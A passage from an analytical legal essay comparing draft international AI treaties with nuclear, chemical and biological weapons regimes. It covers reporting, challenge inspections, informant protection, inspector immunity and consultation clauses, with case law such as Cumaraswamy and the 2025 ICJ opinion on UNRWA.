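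A party that discovers an illegal run on its own territory must stop it and report it to the technical body. This requires a government to supply evidence against itself, and the draft gives it no credit for doing so. A clause treating a prompt report as evidence of due diligence would give governments a reason to comply.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft suggests that the two governments start by notifying each other of major training runs, before they negotiate binding limits. This would let officials learn which information they need before a treaty required full reporting.

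### Inspectors at declared sites

IAEA inspectors routinely visit declared nuclear plants, and between visits the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors can also ask to see other places, normally with 24 hours' notice. Two hours' notice can be enough for another building at a nuclear site they are already visiting.

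Periodic counting works less well for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can weigh uranium and return a month later to see whether any is missing, but the same chips can run a chatbot for customers in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. Article VII of the Coalition draft therefore requires parties to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters are used. The technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic.

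In another method, the operator declares which programs ran on the chips and with what data, and inspectors rerun a sample and compare the results. A false declaration should produce a mismatch. The method cannot detect work on chips that the operator never declared.

If the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance about a cluster, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they are off. Nuclear safeguards have no comparable rule. When the IAEA cannot verify something, it reports this to its Board, and the plant normally keeps running. The AI rule gives operators a strong reason to help inspectors, but an honest company could lose the use of its data centre because the technology for checking it was immature. Under Article III, only the United States and China could veto such a decision.

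### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cannot find a site that a state has hidden. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets any party request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's jurisdiction or control. The requesting state must explain its concern and supply the information behind it. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the team and tells the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the border or airport. The inspected state must let the team in, and the inspectors assess its cooperation in their final report.

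A state that admits the team can still protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the convention through what negotiators called managed access. Under the convention's Verification Annex, for example, it can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way. It can also take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let inspectors inside the perimeter.

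The rules on managed access would need rewriting for AI. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects business records that have little to do with chemical weapons, but logging them off at a data centre could hide what the inspectors came to check.

On the public record, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested one. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead and questions the choice of one target. The argument is strongest for the Barzah research centre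 near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited it in 2017 and reported no prohibited activity, so the three governments could have given the inspectors their new evidence and sent them back.

States prefer milder procedures to challenge inspections. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for technical assistance visits to its own territory after alleged uses of toxic chemicals by Russia, and it received the third report in June 2025, according to CBW Magazine (2025). Such visits need only the consent of the state that asks for them. Requesting a challenge inspection, by contrast, means publicly accusing another state. The accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence and invites a request in return, and the inspection may clear a guilty state if the inspectors find nothing. No state has yet requested one, and the longer this continues, the more dramatic the first request will be.

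The United States and the Soviet Union avoided much of this awkwardness by giving each other annual inspection quotas in their treaties. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, without accusing the other of anything or getting permission for each visit. However, the quota covered only sites on an agreed list.

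Article X of the Coalition draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory. The host state must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. In the meantime, officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

Inspectors who had to wait twenty-four hours could still catch someone hiding a large cluster, because nobody can easily remove thousands of chips and their cooling equipment overnight. They would be too late to catch an illegal training run in progress, since the operator could stop the run and delete the logs within minutes, then send the model elsewhere over the network. The draft provides for searches of vehicles but does not expressly mention data connections.

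### Who can stop an inspection

Suppose China suspects that an American company has hidden 5,000 chips in a warehouse in Nevada. Under the Coalition draft, China can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. Since the council starts with only China and the United States, either country can block an inspection the other requests.

The United States would not break Article X by voting against the inspection, because its duty to open the warehouse begins only when the council calls for one. China could argue that a vote cast to conceal a violation was in bad faith, but it would have to prove the violation, and it wanted the inspection to get that proof. The United States could also block the visit by refusing to approve the inspectors, since both the inspected and requesting parties must approve them.

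The Agency draft's council decides by majority vote, so the United States could not block the inspection alone. Under Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, ten of the 15 members make a quorum. Six votes might then approve an inspection, although it is unclear whether the text requires a majority of those present or of the whole council. On matters of substance, members must first seek consensus for up to 24 hours, so an ally of the inspected state might be able to delay the vote by a day.

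When one state requests an inspection of another under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all council members, currently 31 of 41, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote. To block an inspection of a warehouse on its territory, the United States would therefore need the votes of 31 other governments.

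The chemical weapons rule is the strongest as written, but nobody has used it, so an easy voting rule does not guarantee inspections. The Coalition draft's rule also has a practical defence, which is that the United States and China would probably not sign a treaty that let other governments send inspectors to any building they chose. The American record supports this. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva that provided for very intrusive inspections at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials began to worry about their own secret sites. By 1991 the United States was proposing to give the inspected state more control over access.

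China could also learn from a refusal by comparing it with its satellite images and with reports from its inspectors at declared American data centres, who need no council vote for access. Article V might also help China, because it requires parties to give inspectors timely access to "relevant facilities, transport hubs, and records" while they monitor the gathering of chips into declared sites. China could claim that the warehouse was relevant, but the United States would answer, probably correctly, that the specific rule in Article X governs suspected sites.

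Still, the draft lets its two most important parties, the United States and China, refuse the inspections that would detect serious cheating. A reasonable compromise would be a small annual quota of inspections that require no vote. If each country could demand, say, three inspections a year of undeclared sites in the other's territory, each would know in advance the most it could be made to reveal.

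Every other party has less protection than the United States and China. France or Malaysia would have no vote on an inspection of its own territory, and the ceiling of 20 would give them little protection because the council can change it by consensus. Neither could obtain an inspection in the United States or China without that state's agreement.

### Questions and interviews

Inspectors also need answers from people. The Additional Protocol obliges a state to clarify its declarations when the IAEA asks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex lets inspectors interview staff in the presence of the state's representatives. Governments can formally ask each other for clarification under a separate procedure, usually before an inspection.

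Article IX of the Coalition draft suggests that the United States and China could interview researchers who have worked on restricted AI topics or now work on related ones. The researchers' home states could observe the interviews. The two governments could also place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories.

The article does not say whether a researcher may refuse to answer. In many countries a constitution or human rights treaty would protect someone whose answer might lead to prosecution, which is a risk here because the same article requires parties to punish restricted research. A government can promise to make a researcher available for interview, but it often cannot force the researcher to talk. Assuring researchers that prosecutors would not use their answers would probably produce more information than threatening them.

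Requests for information about a planned training run are easier to enforce because the developer wants approval. The technical body can ask for any related document, and inspectors can withhold approval until the developer provides it, so failing to reply delays the run and costs the developer money. A company hiding an undeclared cluster is not seeking approval, so it does not have this incentive to reply.

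### Making companies comply

Private companies own most data centres, and a treaty between states does not usually bind companies directly. A government can order its own army to admit an inspector, but it must change its domestic law to require the same of companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit people and companies from doing what the convention forbids to states, and to back this with criminal penalties. Each party must also cooperate with the OPCW in all its functions and designate a national authority to deal with it.

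Legislation can take longer than a treaty allows. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and the government did not submit its declarations on the chemical industry until 2000, while the OPCW was already inspecting chemical plants in other countries. A similar delay under the Coalition draft would be much worse, since the chip registers are due after 120 days. Governments should pass the necessary laws before they ratify.

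Article IX of the Coalition draft requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency. The agency would stay in contact with researchers working near the restricted fields, explain the rules, penalise violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. These tasks concern restricted research. Other articles oblige governments to keep chips in declared sites and to prevent illegal training runs, but none specifically requires a penalty for a company that turns an inspector away. By contrast, the US statute on chemical inspections, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry or impede an authorised inspection.

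A state that lacks the necessary laws is still bound. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The rule is older than the convention. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and Britain later argued that its neutrality law had not given it enough power to intervene. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva rejected this argument and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships.

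A company's refusal counts as the state's own act only in certain circumstances. Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, these include cases where the company was following the state's instructions or exercising public powers given to it by law, and cases where the government later adopts the company's conduct as its own. In the *Tehran Hostages* case (1980), the ICJ held that Iran had made the militants' occupation of the US embassy its own act by endorsing it.

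A state can also be responsible for its own failure to control a company, depending on the treaty's wording. Article X of the Coalition draft requires the host nation to grant access within 24 hours, which is an obligation of result. If a company locks inspectors out and the police have not opened the site by the deadline, the state is in breach, even if officials tried to persuade the company to comply.

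The duty to prevent secret training runs reads more like an obligation of conduct, since Article IV requires a party "to not permit" prohibited runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. The Law of the Sea Tribunal considered a similar duty in a 2011 advisory opinion on states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. It held that these states must use due diligence to ensure that the companies follow the rules, and cannot rely only on a contract with the company. A government that controlled its AI firms only through voluntary agreements would probably fail this test.

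### The American exception

The US statute that punishes people for refusing entry to inspectors also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the President decides that the inspection may threaten national security. The US Code also lets the President object to individual inspectors, including any who would pose a risk to the country's "economic well-being", and courts cannot review the objection.

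The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such exception. It lets a state shield sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection, but the state must still allow the inspection. If a President refused one outright, the United States would breach the convention, and it could not use the statute as an excuse because the rule in Article 27 binds it as customary law. The statute itself does not breach the convention until a President uses it. No President is publicly known to have done so, but other countries could still copy the statute.

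A similar statute for AI would do more damage because the companies that run the largest AI clusters also sell computing to military and intelligence agencies. A President could plausibly find a national security reason to close almost any of those clusters to inspectors. It would be better to negotiate the exception openly, as the United States did in its version of the Additional Protocol. That agreement lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance, and other governments knew this from the start. Article VII of the Coalition draft allows different methods for sensitive clusters, such as more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners, but still requires verification.

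Another provision of the statute would conflict with a 24-hour deadline. If consent to a challenge inspection is withheld, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. It must show the judge the evidence the requesting state provided. In the Nevada example, that evidence might be a Chinese intelligence report that China did not want an American judge to see. The chemical convention makes some allowance for constitutional limits on searches when it defines how much access a state must give. The Coalition draft makes none, so a court's delay would put the United States in breach.

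### The Council of Europe's lighter duties

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is not yet in force, requires far less. Under Article 24, a party reports within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report describes what the government has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies, but it does not have to list data centres, models or training runs.

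The convention also leaves out most of what the Coalition draft aims to control. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party could therefore report honestly and on time without mentioning the largest training run in its territory.

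Article 26 requires each party to have at least one domestic mechanism that oversees compliance with the convention. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) distinguishes this duty from the broader principle that AI systems should be subject to oversight, which governments can satisfy with guidelines, audits or technical standards. The Article 26 mechanism has the more specific job of checking compliance with the obligations as the party's own law implements them, so it has little to enforce if that law is weak.

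A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft convention did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member states to apply it fully to companies when ratifying it. The committee was right to object, because a domestic overseer with no authority over private developers would miss most AI work.

Article 26 is stricter than the Coalition draft in requiring domestic overseers to be independent and impartial, and to have the powers, expertise and resources to do their work. The Coalition draft has no such rule for the agencies in its Article IX, so a government could give the job to the ministry that funds its AI laboratories. The drafters could copy the independence requirement in one sentence.

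### Trade secrets and military secrets

The most serious objection to AI inspections is that they would leak secrets, and governments have some reason to fear this. The UN inspectors in Iraq had a lawful mandate to look for prohibited weapons, but in early 1999 press reports revealed that US intelligence had used their access to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

The usual reply to concerns about leaked trade secrets is that inspectors work under strict confidentiality rules. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and IAEA staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. The OPCW classifies the information it receives, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave. The OPCW has inspected chemical plants thousands of times without a well-known leak of trade secrets.

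The US Congress backed such promises with compensation and sanctions. The implementing act, reproduced in FAS's *U.S. Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Legislation*, lets a company sue the US government for compensation if an inspector takes or reveals its confidential business information. The company must present enough evidence to support the claim, and the government must then disprove it. People who leak such information can face US sanctions for at least ten years, and foreign governments that knowingly help them can face sanctions for at least five. Congress made the US government pay because the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its own staff.

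Compensation would be harder to organise for AI. A stolen training method could be worth billions of dollars, and the company might never learn that a competitor had used it. A government liable for such a loss would also have a financial reason to keep inspectors out.

The chemical industry's experience is only partly reassuring, because a chemist can test a sample for sarin without learning how a factory makes its most profitable product, while inspectors who read all of an AI developer's training code and data see how its product is made. The Coalition draft lets inspectors read this material on site under supervision, requires that their access be logged, and prohibits them from removing storage devices or data from the building. The US Senate took a similar precaution in 1997, when it insisted that chemical samples taken in the United States not go to foreign laboratories. These measures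 make copying difficult, but an experienced engineer can still remember a useful idea.

Another part of the draft weakens these protections. Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to pass on only what is relevant, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Article IV lets the technical body request copies of a model during training, including the finished version. If a French company complied, the draft would apparently oblige the technical body to pass the company's model to the governments of its two strongest foreign competitors. That disclosure would be authorised, so the rules against unauthorised disclosure would not prevent it.

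Scher and colleagues defend the sharing rule by arguing that the United States and China will each want to verify compliance through their own analysis. The two countries probably will want this when checking each other, but that is a weaker reason to send them every other country's trade secrets, since the technical body could give them its conclusions without the code and models.

Better instruments could reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA scientists worked on devices that would measure a nuclear warhead and show only whether it passed, not how it was designed. A similar device for a data centre might show only whether the chips had exceeded a training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and current technology probably has flaws that owners could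 exploit. Until then, a state that wants reliable checks will have to let people into its data centres. Before they join, countries without a seat on the council should insist that the technical body keep their companies' code and models secret from other governments.

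## The duty not to obstruct

Under a duty not to obstruct an oversight body, a state must not hide what the body is looking for, interfere with other states' monitoring, arrest inspectors or punish people who give them information. A duty to help the body instead requires the state to act, for example by filing a report or opening a data centre to inspectors.

Treaties often state both a duty to cooperate and a duty not to obstruct because neither is enough alone. A poor state can often excuse a failure to help by showing that it made a reasonable effort, but it cannot excuse obstruction this way, because leaving an inspector alone costs nothing. A state that only refrained from obstructing, however, could decline to unlock a building for inspectors. Article 2(5) of the UN Charter contains a duty of each kind. Members must give the UN "every assistance" in its actions, and must refrain from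 assisting any state against which the UN is taking preventive or enforcement action.

A state can also let inspectors in and then obstruct them. In September 1991, UN inspectors entered a building in Baghdad and found documents on Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. When they refused to hand the documents back, Iraqi troops held 44 of the inspectors in a car park for four days.

### Concealment and interference

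The first arms control rule against obstruction protected satellites. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors at their missile sites, so each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means. Article XII of that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, barred each side from interfering with the other's technical means. It also prohibited "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, such as building in covered shipyards.

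The United States and the Soviet Union soon disagreed about encrypting missile test data. A missile on a test flight radios engineering data to the ground, and each side intercepted the other's transmissions. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force but which both sides said they would respect, banned encryption of this data only where it impeded verification. The United States later accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Soviet officials asked which data the Americans needed, but the Americans would not say, because a precise answer would have revealed what they could intercept. The START I treaty of 1991 avoided this dispute by requiring both sides to broadcast almost all test data unencrypted and to exchange recordings.

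Article X of the Coalition draft borrows the 1972 wording, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Each party undertakes not to interfere with the national technical means of other parties, and not to use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. The draft leaves out the 1972 sentence on existing construction practices. An ordinary roof on a data centre would still be lawful, because it is not put there to defeat verification, but it is less clear whether a military computing hall already built underground would be. Restoring the sentence would settle this for buildings that exist when the agreement enters into force, provided that their owners declare them.

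The rule is less clear about which kinds of monitoring it protects. The Agency draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines national technical means to include "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites and signals collection. Under a literal reading, a company would interfere with lawful monitoring if it fixed a software flaw that a foreign intelligence service was using to watch its servers. This can hardly be the intended meaning. The Coalition draft protects technical means only when a state uses them consistently with general international law, but governments disagree about whether that law allows them to hack foreign computers for information.

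START I suggests a better approach. An AI treaty could list the signals that operators must leave visible, such as a data centre's power use and heat output, and state that routine security measures never count as obstruction. Companies could then encrypt their customers' data without being suspected of obstruction.

### Protecting informants

Satellites are of little use for detecting a small team doing prohibited research on ordinary computers, so the Coalition draft also relies on informants. Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a party credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Parties must prohibit and prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, lawsuits and imprisonment.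 Confidentiality agreements cannot bar a protected disclosure, and mistreating an informant violates the Coalition agreement.

Although this is a duty to refrain, a government would have to pass new laws to comply with it, because its prosecutors would otherwise apply existing secrecy laws. Suppose an American official tells China about a secret military chip cluster that breaks the agreement. The US Espionage Act allows life imprisonment, and in some cases death, for passing defence information to a foreign government. American whistleblower laws for intelligence staff protect reports to inspectors general and congressional committees, but not to China. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public-interest defence, and Chinese law allows life sentences for giving state secrets to foreigners.

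Article X treats criminal action against an informant as retaliation and makes no exception for classified information. The United States would therefore break the agreement by prosecuting the official. To comply, each party would have to create a defence in its secrecy law for protected disclosures and bar its agencies from withdrawing informants' security clearances as punishment. It would also have to prevent companies from suing over trade secrets that an informant revealed in a protected report.

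Few governments would agree to let their officials report directly to a rival. They might accept a narrower defence for officials who report to the Coalition Technical Body about the location and use of chips, as long as the reports left out unrelated military secrets. European law is only a partial model. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act, but those protections do not override the rules on classified information.

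The technical body's duty to share all its information with the United States and China would undermine even the narrower defence. Article X also forbids the body to reveal an informant's identity unless strictly necessary, but this would protect a Chinese engineer who reported a hidden cluster only if it overrode the duty to share. Even then, the details of the report might identify the engineer to the Chinese government. The drafters should exempt informants' reports from the sharing rule, at least until the body has removed identifying details.

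The draft also requires parties to offer informants asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues say that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards protects informants from their own governments. Asylum would help informants who manage to leave, but not an engineer whose passport the state had already confiscated.

### Immunity for staff and experts

An oversight body cannot work independently if the states it examines can sue or arrest its staff. Article 105 of the Charter gives the UN, in each member's territory, the privileges and immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which has 162 parties, specifies them. Police may not enter UN premises without permission, and governments may not search or confiscate UN property. National courts cannot try officials for what they say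 or do in their official capacity.

Section 22 of the convention gives similar protection to experts on mission, who work for the UN without joining its staff. The 40 members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI would probably qualify. The immunity exists for the UN's benefit, not the individual's. The Secretary-General must waive it if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not prejudice the UN's interests.

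The leading case concerns Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 a magazine interview quoted him on allegations that businesses had influenced Malaysian courts. Companies and lawyers sued him for defamation in Kuala Lumpur, eventually claiming $112 million in four lawsuits.

The UN determined that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official capacity. In January 1997 its legal counsel asked Malaysia to "promptly advise" its courts of his immunity, according to the United Nations (1998). Malaysia's foreign minister instead gave the trial court a certificate that did not mention the UN's finding and left the judge to decide whether the interview was part of the mission. The judge declined to recognise the immunity at that stage and ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs, and Cumaraswamy's appeals failed.

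A UN organ then asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which the Court gave in *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999). The judges held by fourteen votes to one that Section 22 applied and that Cumaraswamy was immune for his words in the interview. They held by thirteen to two that the government should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding. They also held that the courts should have decided the immunity question at the start of the case and, unanimously, that Cumaraswamy should not bear any of the costs. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*, the judge agreed that the convention applied, but he had voted against the two points on the government's obligations.

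The Malaysian government breached its obligations mainly by failing to pass on the UN's finding to its courts, even though it had not sued anyone itself. A similar case could arise if a member of the Scientific Panel told a journalist that a company had hidden dangerous test results and the company sued. The government would have to send the UN's finding to the court promptly, and the court could set it aside only for "the most compelling reasons". The company might still have a remedy, because the 1946 convention requires the UN to provide a way of settling such disputes.

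### The 2025 opinion on Israel and the UN

The court returned to these duties in a much larger dispute over UNRWA, the UN agency that provides schools, clinics and aid for Palestinian refugees. Israel accused UNRWA employees of taking part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. On 28 October 2024, its parliament passed two laws. One barred UNRWA from operating in what Israel regards as its territory, including East Jerusalem, and the other barred Israeli authorities from any contact with the agency. That December, the UN General Assembly asked the court what duties Israel had towards the UN, other international organisations and other states working in the occupied Palestinian territory.

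In *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), an advisory opinion of 22 October, all eleven judges of the International Court of Justice agreed that Israel, as the occupying power, must ensure that the population has essential supplies. By ten votes to one, they held that Israel must cooperate in good faith with the UN by giving it "every assistance" in any action it takes in accordance with the Charter. By the same margin, they held that Israel must respect the UN's immunities under Article 105 and the 1946 convention. The General Assembly had not asked whether Israel had broken these obligations, and the court did not rule on that question.

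The court read the duty to cooperate as including duties not to obstruct the UN's functions and to consult and negotiate over any differences. It held that the UN's immunities continue during armed conflict and that no member may revoke them on its own. A government that suspects UN staff of abusing their immunity must use the existing procedures. It can cooperate with the UN's internal investigation, ask the Secretary-General for a waiver, and, if a dispute remains, use Section 30 of the convention, under which both sides must accept an advisory opinion as decisive. The court found that the information before it did not establish that a lack of neutrality had made UNRWA partial in delivering aid.

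Vice-President Sebutinde dissented. In her separate opinion, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), she argues that the duty of assistance covers only enforcement action by the Security Council. She also argues that UNRWA's immunities in Israel came from a provisional 1967 exchange of letters that Israel could end, and that the UN's investigations had not resolved Israel's legitimate security concerns.

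Three judges in the majority also disagreed about how far Article 2(5) goes. Abraham and Cleveland argued in a joint declaration that it requires assistance only with UN actions that legally bind the member, because otherwise it would turn recommendations into orders. Xue (2025), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Xue*, replied that "any action" has no such limit and can include action by the General Assembly. She noted that Israel had taken this broad view in 1966. The opinion does not settle the disagreement. It requires Article 2(5) to be interpreted together with the Charter's rules on what each organ may do, which all three judges could accept.

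An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also criticizes the court's reasoning on revocation. It compares Israel's position to a host state's right to expel a diplomat and argues that the court relied on procedure without fully rebutting this comparison. The comparison seems weak for UN staff, because a diplomat represents another government, which can expel someone in return, while the UN has no territory from which to expel anyone. Still, the court could have avoided this criticism by explaining why the rule on diplomats does not apply.

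Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion, The National (2025) reported. Israeli forces have since taken over more UNRWA property. On 25 August 2026 they entered a training centre in East Jerusalem, and Prime Minister Netanyahu justified the seizure by saying that UNRWA employees had been involved in terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *UNRWA ACCOUNT TARGETED* reports that the Jerusalem District Court rejected UNRWA's claim of immunity and ordered a bank to transfer about $3 million from the agency's account to the city for unpaid property tax.

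Secretary-General Guterres answered the seizure with a letter citing Section 30. That section leads to another advisory opinion rather than a lawsuit, despite the headline of Rosenberg (2026), *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem*. Israel has agreed in advance to accept an opinion under Section 30 as decisive, which it had not done for the 2025 opinion. Israel argues that UNRWA has no property rights in the land, which the Jewish National Fund has owned since 1937. This argument is hard to reconcile with the 2025 opinion, in which the test is whether a site serves the agency's mandate and the UN's own view of whether it is UN premises carries great weight. The same reasoning would protect an AI body that rented its offices or server rooms.

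### Which findings would reach an AI body

Much of the 2025 opinion would apply to an AI body that was part of the UN, such as the Scientific Panel. A government could not prosecute the Panel's experts for their findings or confiscate their papers, and it would have to take any complaint about them to the UN. But it would not have to let them into a data centre, because the UN generally needs a state's consent to operate in that state's own territory, as the court confirmed.

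The judges' disagreement over Article 2(5) would matter if the Panel sent governments a questionnaire. Under Abraham and Cleveland's narrower reading, a government could ignore it, because nothing binding requires a reply. Under Xue's reading, the government would owe the Panel at least some support. The narrower reading seems safer for now, since the General Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand answers. But Abraham and Cleveland accept that Article 105 and the 1946 convention are themselves binding, so under either reading a government could not punish the experts for asking.

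China would be a difficult case because it joined the 1946 convention with a reservation to Section 30, so it has not agreed to treat an advisory opinion as decisive. The UN could still ask for an ordinary opinion, but China would not have to accept the answer. The UN asked for one in 1989, when Romania, which had a similar reservation, prevented a UN expert from travelling.

These Charter rules would not protect an independent organisation such as WAICO or the agencies in the two MIRI drafts. The 2025 opinion requires Israel to facilitate relief by other organisations, but on the basis of the law of occupation, which is unrelated to AI inspections. It also states that its finding on the UN's immunities does not affect those of other organisations. Even a UN specialised agency would need its members to accept a separate 1947 convention. In 1980 the court found that the WHO and its members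 owed each other good faith. An independent body could still rely on that principle, but it is much less specific than a rule against searching an office.

An independent AI body would therefore need its own immunity provisions. The IAEA has had a separate agreement on its immunities since 1959, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the same protection from arrest as diplomats. Article X of the Coalition draft regulates inspectors' access but gives them no immunity. The founding treaty should include the basic protections rather than leave them to a separate agreement with each host government. If the immunities came only from a host agreement, the host could end them by ending the agreement, as Sebutinde thought Israel could.

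### When an objection becomes obstruction

A state can also obstruct an oversight body by using a right the treaty gives it. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state may object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. States can have legitimate reasons to object, for example if an inspector has leaked information. But if "repeated refusal" of inspectors would impede inspections, the agreement allows the Director General to refer the matter to the agency's Board.

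In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said Iran had effectively removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country, including people with unique knowledge of uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted this but said Iran had used its right in a way that "directly and seriously" affected the agency's work. Iran replied that it was exercising a legal right in response to political pressure from the United States and three European governments at the IAEA Board.

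Iran's explanation made its legal position worse because it was a complaint about governments. Even if justified, the complaint did not show that any inspector had done anything wrong. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, but Iran had not done so by the time it suspended cooperation with the agency in 2025.

The same test would work for an AI treaty. A state's refusals amount to obstruction if they leave the body without the skills it needs and the state will not accept equally skilled replacements. The state's reasons also matter, because an objection to one person's conduct or past employment is more credible than one to everyone of a particular nationality or expertise.

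Suppose a Chinese data centre runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and the technical body has nine inspectors who can interpret the chips' records. China may lawfully reject one to protect trade secrets because she worked for Nvidia until last year. If over two years it rejects all nine without explanation and accepts only specialists in Nvidia chips, it is obstructing the body, even though each refusal would have been lawful by itself.

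China's good faith would be harder to judge if it rejected all nine inspectors because each had worked for a competitor. The concern would be reasonable, since most people who know AI chips well learned about them in industry. The answer would depend on what China offered instead. Accepting inspectors the technical body had trained itself, or letting one of the nine work under close supervision, would suggest good faith.

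The Coalition draft sets no limit on how many inspectors a party may refuse. A referral rule like the IAEA's would not be enough, because China or the United States could block any action by the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful rule that a state that has received notice of an inspection may not remove an inspector it has already accepted. The drafters could also set a minimum by requiring, for example, that each party always have at least five approved inspectors for every type of AI chip on its register. If the number fell below five, the technical body could fill the gap from its own list without waiting for a vote.

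## Consultation among the parties within the UN framework

A government that suspects another of cheating often wants to ask about it before making a public accusation. A general duty to cooperate is little help, since the other government can point to other ways it is cooperating. A duty to consult is narrower and harder to evade because it lets one party raise a specific question and obliges another to take it up. A good clause also sets a deadline and identifies who steps in if the answer is unsatisfactory.

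Consultation can lead a government to explain itself, hand over documents, invite a visit or change its plans. A binding ruling has to come from a council, arbitrators or a court that the parties have accepted. Consultation also leaves a record of what each government claimed and when, and a false answer may later count as evidence of bad faith.

### One clause in two treaties

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors and no council, so its parties depend heavily on consultation. Under Article V, they undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving "any problems" with the convention's objective or application. They may also do this through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations" and in accordance with the Charter. A party can seek consultation without alleging a breach, for example to ask about an unclear declaration.

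*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) reports that the BWC's negotiators took this wording from the 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. The seabed clause let a party verify others' compliance by its own means, with another party's help or through UN procedures. The BWC's negotiators kept the UN procedures but left out verification.

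The Environmental Modification Convention prohibits the hostile use of techniques that could, for example, cause earthquakes or change the weather. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), records that the General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Article V of the treaty repeats the BWC clause and adds that the UN procedures may include a Consultative Committee of Experts.

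Any party can ask for this committee, and the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, must convene it within a month. Each party may appoint an expert. The committee reports its findings of fact and the views its members expressed. It does not vote on matters of substance, so an accused state cannot block the report by withholding consent. No party is known to have asked for the committee, so its value is untested.

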